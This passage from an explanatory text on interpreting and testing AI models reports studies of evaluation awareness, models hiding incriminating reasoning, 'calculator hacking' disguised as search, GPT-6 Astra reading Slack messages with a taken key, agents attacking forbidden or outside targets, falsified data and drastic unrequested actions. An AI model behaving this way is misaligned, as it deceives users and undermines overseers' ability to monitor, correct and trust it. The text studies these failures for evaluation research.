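Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person described by a few facts, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The second question in these pairs described another person from the same dataset who differed in at most two facts. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which gives scores from 11% to 36.5%.

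The average score differs widely between topics. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Explanations led all the observers to the wrong prediction in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones.

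### Do these explanations help people?

That study used five language models as observers, so its results show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that people can use it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 volunteers as well as language models. Participants saw a yes-or-no question that required some general knowledge, and the answer from GPT-4, a model released by OpenAI in 2023. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without seeing its explanation and later after seeing it.

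With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy amounts to about 15 extra correct predictions in 700, which could be due to chance, although Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent across people and language models. The language models gained far more, about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. They are poor stand-ins for human users, because their predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match half the time.

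The participants' notes help explain the small gain. They did well when an explanation named a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used it to predict the answer to a question about how many students could count on lunch at school. But some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail that turned out not to matter. Overall, participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to release a model.

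### Does a model know something about itself that others don't?

An explanation might help an observer only because it contains sensible thoughts about the question, which another model could have supplied. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored between 30.2% and 35.9%, depending on the family, and the replacements between 28% and 33.2%. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of some private self-knowledge. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, and explanations from other models provided most of the benefit.

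*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in a different test. The researchers built software called CHIVE that runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags odd behaviour and investigates it by editing the prompt and running the first model again.

One investigation concerned Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model. A user had asked it to explain code containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, typically 2 to 9. After the software renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so it had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

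Every such experiment shows whether an edit changes the behaviour, so it can be turned into a question with a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer these questions about themselves. Both improved substantially, even on types of prompt not used in training, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. The researchers then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on facts about both their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model did.

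The two findings can both be right because one concerns large models' explanations in ordinary prose and the other concerns yes-or-no predictions by small models after special training. In either case, a developer who wants to forecast a model's behaviour can ask a different model with little loss of accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write full explanations, with less success. The explanations helped weak observers predict the model's behavior but misled strong ones, because they included confident but often incorrect claims about the effects of edits.

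### Reading the activations

Developers can also bypass the model's own words and examine its activations. Reading them directly is hopeless because, as in the lender's network, each unit mixes many things together. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites the list of activations at one point in the model, a, as a sum of fixed patterns:

a ≈ b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

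Here b is a constant list of numbers, each d is a pattern the autoencoder learned, called a feature, and each s is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training forces nearly all the s's to be zero, so only a few features are active at once. A feature might respond to legal language or to the name of a city, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. To check a label, they can strengthen or remove the feature and see whether the model's output changes as expected. The sum only approximates the original activations, so part of them remains unexplained.

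A list of active features still doesn't show how the model gets from one to another. A circuit is a set of features or units, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that features for Texas were active between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

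For *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all the weights fixed at zero, so that each unit had few connections to disentangle. In one of these models, they isolated a handful of units that determine whether it closes quoted text in computer code with a single or a double quotation mark. The model could still do the task when they disabled everything else, and it failed when they disabled those units. This comes close to a full explanation of one behaviour, but the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and sparse models need much more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability.

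### Does it improve predictions?

In these examples the researchers showed that they had found a real part of the mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues asked whether tools of this sort improve predictions about behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely it was that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In some trials Opus saw only the conversation. In others it could also consult one of three tools that read the activations of the model under study:

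| Tool | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The 15 most active features at each chosen word or part of a word, with labels |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A written description of the activations at each chosen point |
| Activation oracle | Answers to free-form questions about the activations in a chosen passage |

None of the tools helped. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma-3-27B, access to a tool changed the AUC (0.5 is guesswork) by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B, and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. The researchers also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve each tool's instructions and settings, without success.

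The tools influenced Opus's predictions, but they misled it about as often as they informed it. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests called auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to hide a quirk and an investigator tries to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think those tests were easier in one respect. A model trained to keep a word secret may have that concept active inside the network even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so the concept stands out. But Gemma's mistake about the code came from parameter names in the prompt, so an investigator who finds "max" and "min" among the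 active features learns nothing new.

The experiment did not cover circuits, which might contain the missing causal links. It also barred the predictor from altering activations, because that would have been close to running the test whose result it had to predict. The tools did not improve on predictions made from a careful reading of the conversation, which they should have done even though nobody knows how accurate a perfect predictor could have been.

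### Judging explanations by the decisions they enable

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to make that comparison with a simple alternative routinely. They argue that research on explaining networks lacks an agreed measure of success, and propose judging an explanation by whether it leads someone to take a useful action they would not otherwise have taken. The action might be correcting training data, overriding a doubtful diagnosis or refusing to deploy a model. They ask researchers to specify the action precisely and show that it works.

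Under this standard, an explanation has to compete with ordinary methods such as rewriting a prompt or fine-tuning, not just with other explanations. If it is meant for doctors, researchers should test whether doctors make better decisions with it. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that much current work would fall short. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers drew a complaint from at least one reviewer that they had too little practical use.

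Orgad and colleagues answer several objections. David Bau, a computer scientist who studies how networks work internally, has defended research driven by curiosity, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such research should continue, and ask only that researchers also keep track of what their findings make possible. Other researchers think that safety is the only goal worth pursuing, and that explanations may do harm if they help developers build more capable models. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader aim that includes performance, but they say little about how to weigh that danger.

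Sceptics also doubt that explanations will ever beat simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack evidence that they do, but reply that the field is young and already has some successes, mostly in changing models rather than predicting their behaviour. They argue less convincingly that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment, meaning that its aims match human goals, without looking inside it. Even if testing from outside can't establish alignment, current tools for looking inside may not be able to either.

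A strict test of usefulness can undervalue findings that later methods for checking a model's reasoning may depend on. The Texas experiment, for example, showed that Claude had combined two facts instead of recalling a memorised answer, but it would rate poorly on such a test because it changed no decision about the model.

### Explaining an answer and predicting the next one

An explanation can be accurate about one output without helping people predict the next. In Hase and Bansal's study, the network gave a positive rating to a sentence that began "A bittersweet film". The explanation method Anchor identified "bittersweet" as sufficient for that rating. In the follow-up sentence, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and other words changed too, and the network rated it negative. The explanation applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help people predict the second rating.

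Thinking of a possible cause is also fairly easy once the behaviour is known. Karvonen and colleagues took four puzzling behaviours, such as a reply in Russian to an English prompt, that other researchers had explained with the natural-language autoencoder. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The hard part was knowing which guess was right, which an investigator normally has to test by changing something and running the model again.

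Anyone who has the new input and can run the model doesn't need an explanation to predict the output. Thirty runs were enough to answer the question about the renamed parameters, and a CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars. Explanations are more valuable for finding inputs that nobody would otherwise try. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see the $350,000 multiplier and knew where it would go wrong.

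Editing a prompt can't settle some questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has used tools that read a model's activations to investigate this before release. The tools' errors would be hardest to detect on questions like this, so their failure on questions with known answers is a reason for caution.

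## How well does running a model before release show what it will do afterwards?

Before release, testers don't have the inputs that users will send, so they use substitutes. They can write cases themselves, have another model invent scenarios, or replay users' conversations with an earlier model.

### Cases that people write

A behavioural test suite is a collection of inputs, each with a requirement that the output must meet. CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, uses three types of requirement:

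| Test | Requirement | Model that rates film reviews | Lender's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The model gets simple cases right | "I didn't enjoy it" is negative | An applicant with no income doesn't get a loan |
| Invariance | An irrelevant change leaves the output the same | Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" has no effect | Rewording the stated purpose of the loan has no effect |
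| Directional expectation | A relevant change never moves the output the wrong way | Adding "The ending was dreadful" doesn't make the rating more positive | A higher income doesn't lower the score |

Testers can run invariance and directional tests on thousands of unlabelled real inputs, because these tests don't require knowing the correct answer. A test suite is also easy to rerun on every new version, but it covers only situations that somebody thought of. The researchers who built the pneumonia models in the 1990s would have been unlikely to write a test about asthma before they found the asthma rule.

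### Models that write and grade the tests

Developers and outside evaluators now often have a language model write tests. One tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Petri audit works.

A person first writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. It might describe a company where the tested model discovers documents that prove fraud. An auditor model then builds the scenario and plays everyone else in it. When the tested model tries to use a tool, for example to open a file or send an email, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and gives it scores from 1 to 10, including one for how concerning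 the tested model's behaviour was.

Bloom, another Anthropic tool from 2025, takes a description of one behaviour, such as flattering the user, and generates many scenarios to measure how often the behaviour occurs.

The judge can make mistakes too. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand and compared several judges' scores with those labels. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched the labels more closely than Petri's default judge, which scores everything at once.

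Automated audits are good at showing that a failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it will be because the auditor tries to provoke it. A model that misbehaves in 20% of audits may do so in one in 50,000 real conversations, or in none.

### What a clean result proves

To estimate how common a failure is, testers need a large random sample of realistic conversations, and even then they can miss rare failures. If a model fails in a share p of all conversations, the chance that n independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if testers see no failure in 100,000 conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 per 100,000.

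The same formula gives the chance of catching a failure at least once:

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100,000 conversations | Chance in 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 9.5% |

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test of 1 million, but a service that handled 10 million conversations a day would produce it once a day on average. Testers would need to run about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it before release.

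These figures assume that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the upper limit after 100,000 clean conversations doubles to 6 per 100,000. The figures also assume that the test conversations are a random sample of what users will later send. Testing 100,000 variations on 50 invented scenarios reveals a lot about those scenarios but much less about other situations.

### Replaying real conversations

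OpenAI has tried to meet the last requirement by using its own chat records. In deployment simulation, a candidate model answers real messages that users sent to its predecessor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the procedure into five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model, Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. The part they keep is the prefix.
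2. The candidate model, X, writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. Auditing software searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze the grading instructions for every item, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After X's release, the same graders examine a sample of its real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

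For a type of misbehaviour c, Williams and colleagues write the forecast rate as r_c(X → Y), where X is the model that writes the reply and Y is the model whose conversations supplied the prefixes. They write X's real rate after release as r_c(X). For example, r_c(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves when it answers messages that people originally sent to GPT-5.2.

The researchers applied the method to the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. They excluded business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the forecasts don't cover those groups.

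The study tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. Some were disallowed content, such as hateful text or help with violent crime, and others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the replies.

### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared how well deployment simulation and an existing OpenAI test, Challenging Prompts, predict whether a given problem will become more or less common with a new model. Challenging Prompts consists of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and it covers only nine types of disallowed content. Among those nine, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 types, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with changes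 of that size.

The gap between 92% and 54% narrows when extremist content is excluded or smaller changes are included. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts, the older test, concerned extremist content. It had recorded no failures there by any of the models, so it predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

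Predicting the actual rate is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some much worse:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
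|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

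The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, which no one could have foreseen from the old rate. It also predicted that the model would present falsehoods as true half as often as before, but the rate rose slightly.

Before looking at the results, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a very simple one, that every rate would stay the same. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the real count of K flagged replies out of N:

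score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and large errors about common problems raise the score the most. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 types but not on average (p = 0.66), so the study does not support the hypothesis.

Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which made a prediction of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer can't tell before release which categories will change that much. The size of the predicted change isn't a safe guide either, because one of the largest predicted changes, a drop in calculator hacking, was in the wrong direction.

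The timing also weakens the evidence slightly. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The figures above come from this second set. The first forecasts did not significantly beat either "no change" (p = 0.64) or estimates based on Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

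The second set beat the Challenging Prompts estimates in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirmation because they found and corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results, although the correction made those estimates stronger.

### Calculator hacking

The clearest success and the worst failure of running a model before release both concern what OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations during the period. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect, their auditing software found the behaviour without being told to look for it.

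This is one fairly common behaviour, and it was found after the fact. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no new type of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. Assuming their audit never misses a type that appears ten or more times, they calculate that they would have detected any that occurred in more than about 3 per 100,000 replies, but they could have missed rarer ones.

The simulation then underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was almost solved, but it became three times as common.

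To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran an additional simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. This lets them split the error in two:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error of the forecast. The first bracket is the prefix error. In both of its simulations, the same model writes the replies under the same conditions, so any difference comes from what users were asking about. The second bracket is the environment error. Here the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from how the simulation runs the model. For example, a browsing tool might not work as it does in the real product. The two errors can cancel out. If the prefixes double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast matches the real rate.

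Most of the largest errors, including the one about calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. A developer can also measure environment error before a release by simulating the model that is already on the market and comparing the result with its real conversations.

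Even with a perfect environment, the rates would still change over time. They typically varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a longer period.

### When the model uses tools

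A chat reply usually depends only on the conversation. The actions of an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, also depend on files, websites and other programs, which may have changed since the original conversation. Testing an unreleased agent on the live systems would be dangerous because it could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

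In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw a real ending and a simulated ending of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four, which is about the rate expected from random guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own past tasks in this simulated environment, it also misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original runs.

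The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The realism tests support that forecast indirectly, but a direct test would compare it with what GPT-5.5 did after release, as the researchers did with their chat forecasts.

### When the model recognises the test

Language models can behave more carefully when they recognise that they are being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests based on behaviour.

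Williams and colleagues measured whether a model recognizes that it is being tested in three ways. First, they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment. Third, they searched that reasoning for any discussion of how someone would grade or monitor it.

| GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
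|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as tests | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 61.9–76.0% (alignment tests only) | 0.12% |

The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The share classified as tests was 5.1%, almost the same as in real use.

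The first measure shows only that the model can distinguish a test from real use when asked. It may not consider the question while it is working. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the mentions in its reasoning probably underestimates how often it recognises one.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could spot tests among 746 transcripts from many sources. The AUC ranged from 0.76 (for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (for Claude Opus 4.6), where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial model families tested, the newest model was the best at spotting tests.

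Li and colleagues also found that models judge whether a transcript looks like real use partly by the style of the model that wrote the replies, which complicates the use of replayed conversations. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. When the researchers deleted up to nine messages from the end of a conversation and had another model rewrite them, the original author's effect remained about as strong.

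In a deployment simulation, the new model continues conversations in which the old model wrote the earlier replies. But when OpenAI measured evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. The close match with real use therefore doesn't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

### Making invented tests more realistic

Simulations that start from real conversations can't cover dangerous situations that rarely occur, so developers still need invented scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's scenarios more convincing. They showed each tested model a Petri transcript and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. The models chose the Petri transcript in only 1% to 14% of cases, depending on the model.

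In the improved version, the auditor drafts four candidates for each of its moves. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the process repeats once. The copy then picks the candidate that looks most like real use.

| Petri transcript judged more realistic | Standard audit | Improved audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
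| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

For coding tasks, running the tested model inside ordinary coding-agent software also helped, so that its instructions and tools matched those in real use. The models could still tell most audits from real conversations.

Greater realism also changed which problems the audits found. In the standard audits, Sonnet 4.6 often received blunt requests for something harmful, and it refused. In the realistic versions, the harmful step was part of routine work for a plausible employer, and Sonnet 4.6 more often took it, in many cases after identifying the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits. Its worst scores in the standard audits came from cases where it found evidence of wrongdoing, could not reach a human, and took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits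 rarely created such a situation. An artificial test can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

In the more realistic audits, the auditor drifted further from the situation in the seed instruction, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticism often strayed from the purpose of the test. When the researchers instead used the same computing power for longer audits with more attempts, they found more severe misbehaviour but in less realistic conversations. Developers may prefer the longer audits if they want to find as many problems as possible, and the realistic ones if they suspect the model of behaving well only for the test.

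### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used simulation and invented tests before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, presents Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the simulation, both models completed the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, an employee had asked Astra to find out why a program was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took the program's secret access key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

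The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be due to chance in sampling. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That result is reassuring only if the models' written reasoning reveals most of their awareness. The same system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Transformer, a publication on AI, points out that Astra's true rate of awareness may therefore be higher than measured.

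Another of OpenAI's tests gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. The company designed this test after its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during an earlier test in July 2026. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI says this does not prove Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test involved only two planted targets in an unusual kind of task.

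Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face incident, viewed such results less favourably. Transformer quotes him as saying that a fall from a high rate to about zero in several specific behaviours suggested "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI had suppressed individual symptoms and left their cause in place. OpenAI says that it didn't build training exercises to match this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The zero alone isn't enough to tell which view is right, and tests that differ more from the training would be better evidence.

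The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was one of two outside organisations that also tested Astra before its release. AISI gave it simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by writing malicious code for other people's software projects. When the instructions forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

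Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out flaws in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions.

Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, had three days to test Astra. In one scenario, about research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. By the formula above, its true rate with that prompt is probably below 0.015%.

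That figure describes Astra's behaviour in Apollo's scenario, which Astra may have recognised as a test. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, because of this awareness and the short testing period. More runs of the same scenario would narrow the statistical margin, but Astra could still recognise the scenario as a test.

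### Who can run such a preview?

The developer has the best material for this method because it holds the records of recent conversations. OpenAI says that the software only has to be built once, after which a developer can reuse existing conversations and graders for each new model. The company doesn't present the method as a replacement for tests of rare, severe failures, since the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, points out that some problems will also appear only when people start using a new model in new ways. She proposes looking for these after release in how users respond to the model.

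Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because OpenAI made the forecasts and checked them itself on private data. In work involving AISI researchers, Li and colleagues ran an outside test of one part of the method, replacing the last messages in a conversation, but they did not check any forecast of misbehaviour rates.

Researchers without access to a company's private conversations can run the simulation on public ones, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million that people held with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

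Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's full reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for the deceptive and otherwise misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six types of misbehaviour involving tool use and longer tasks as for the other types. The WildChat conversations are old and short, and about two thirds of those sampled have at most two user messages. They therefore represent everyday chat reasonably well but work with agents poorly.

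Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and the researchers ranked the models by how many answers GPT-5.4 graded as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published comparison based on Petri, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The researchers warn that both methods may mostly be measuring common faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse, rather than dangerous tendencies. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may grade other OpenAI models too favourably, although the ranking hardly changed when they used an older OpenAI model as the judge.

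An organisation can test a model on its own past cases before deploying it. Before the bank adopts a new language model for its customer-service assistant, it can send the model past questions through the API, using only those from customers who have agreed to this, and have employees grade the answers. Unlike outside researchers, the bank knows what its customers ask, and it can run the test with its own system prompt and a copy of its database, which keeps the environment error small.

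Its sample will be much smaller than OpenAI's, though. If the bank's employees check 3,000 answers and find no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At 10,000 questions a day, that would be ten serious mistakes a day. The bank would benefit from adding cases on subjects where mistakes would do the most harm, such as fraud or missed mortgage payments, and reporting those results separately, because they don't show how often mistakes occur overall.

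## What can be proved about a model, or about a repair to it?

More test runs make a failure less likely to go unnoticed, but they rarely rule it out. Formal verification can rule it out by proving that a stated property holds for every input in a stated region. Someone first defines the region, such as all sensor readings within 1% of a given one, and the property the output must have there, such as giving the same warning every time. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof. It may find one, find an input that violates the property (a counterexample), or run out of time.

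### Working out bounds by hand

The simplest method is to calculate the lowest and highest values each unit in the network can take. For example, a unit might compute relu(2a − b), where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0, as in the lender's network. If two sensors report a = 1 and b = 0.5, and each may be wrong by up to 0.1, then a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and b between 0.4 and 0.6.

- 2a lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
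- 2a − b is at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and at most 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8.
- relu leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output lies between 1.2 and 1.8.

If an alarm sounds whenever the output exceeds 1, these three lines prove that it will sound for every combination of the two errors.

Interval bounds always contain the true range, but they can be too wide. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, each term also lies between 0 and 1, and the method gives a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1 because it treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. This slack builds up in a network with many layers, so a verifier may fail to prove a property that is true.

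Splitting the region into cases tightens the bounds. When x is between 0 and 0.5, the bounds shrink to −0.5 and 0.5, and the other half gives the same result. With ten equal pieces, the bounds are −0.1 and 0.1. But splitting each of the lender's 20 facts into ten pieces would produce 10²⁰ cases, far too many to check.

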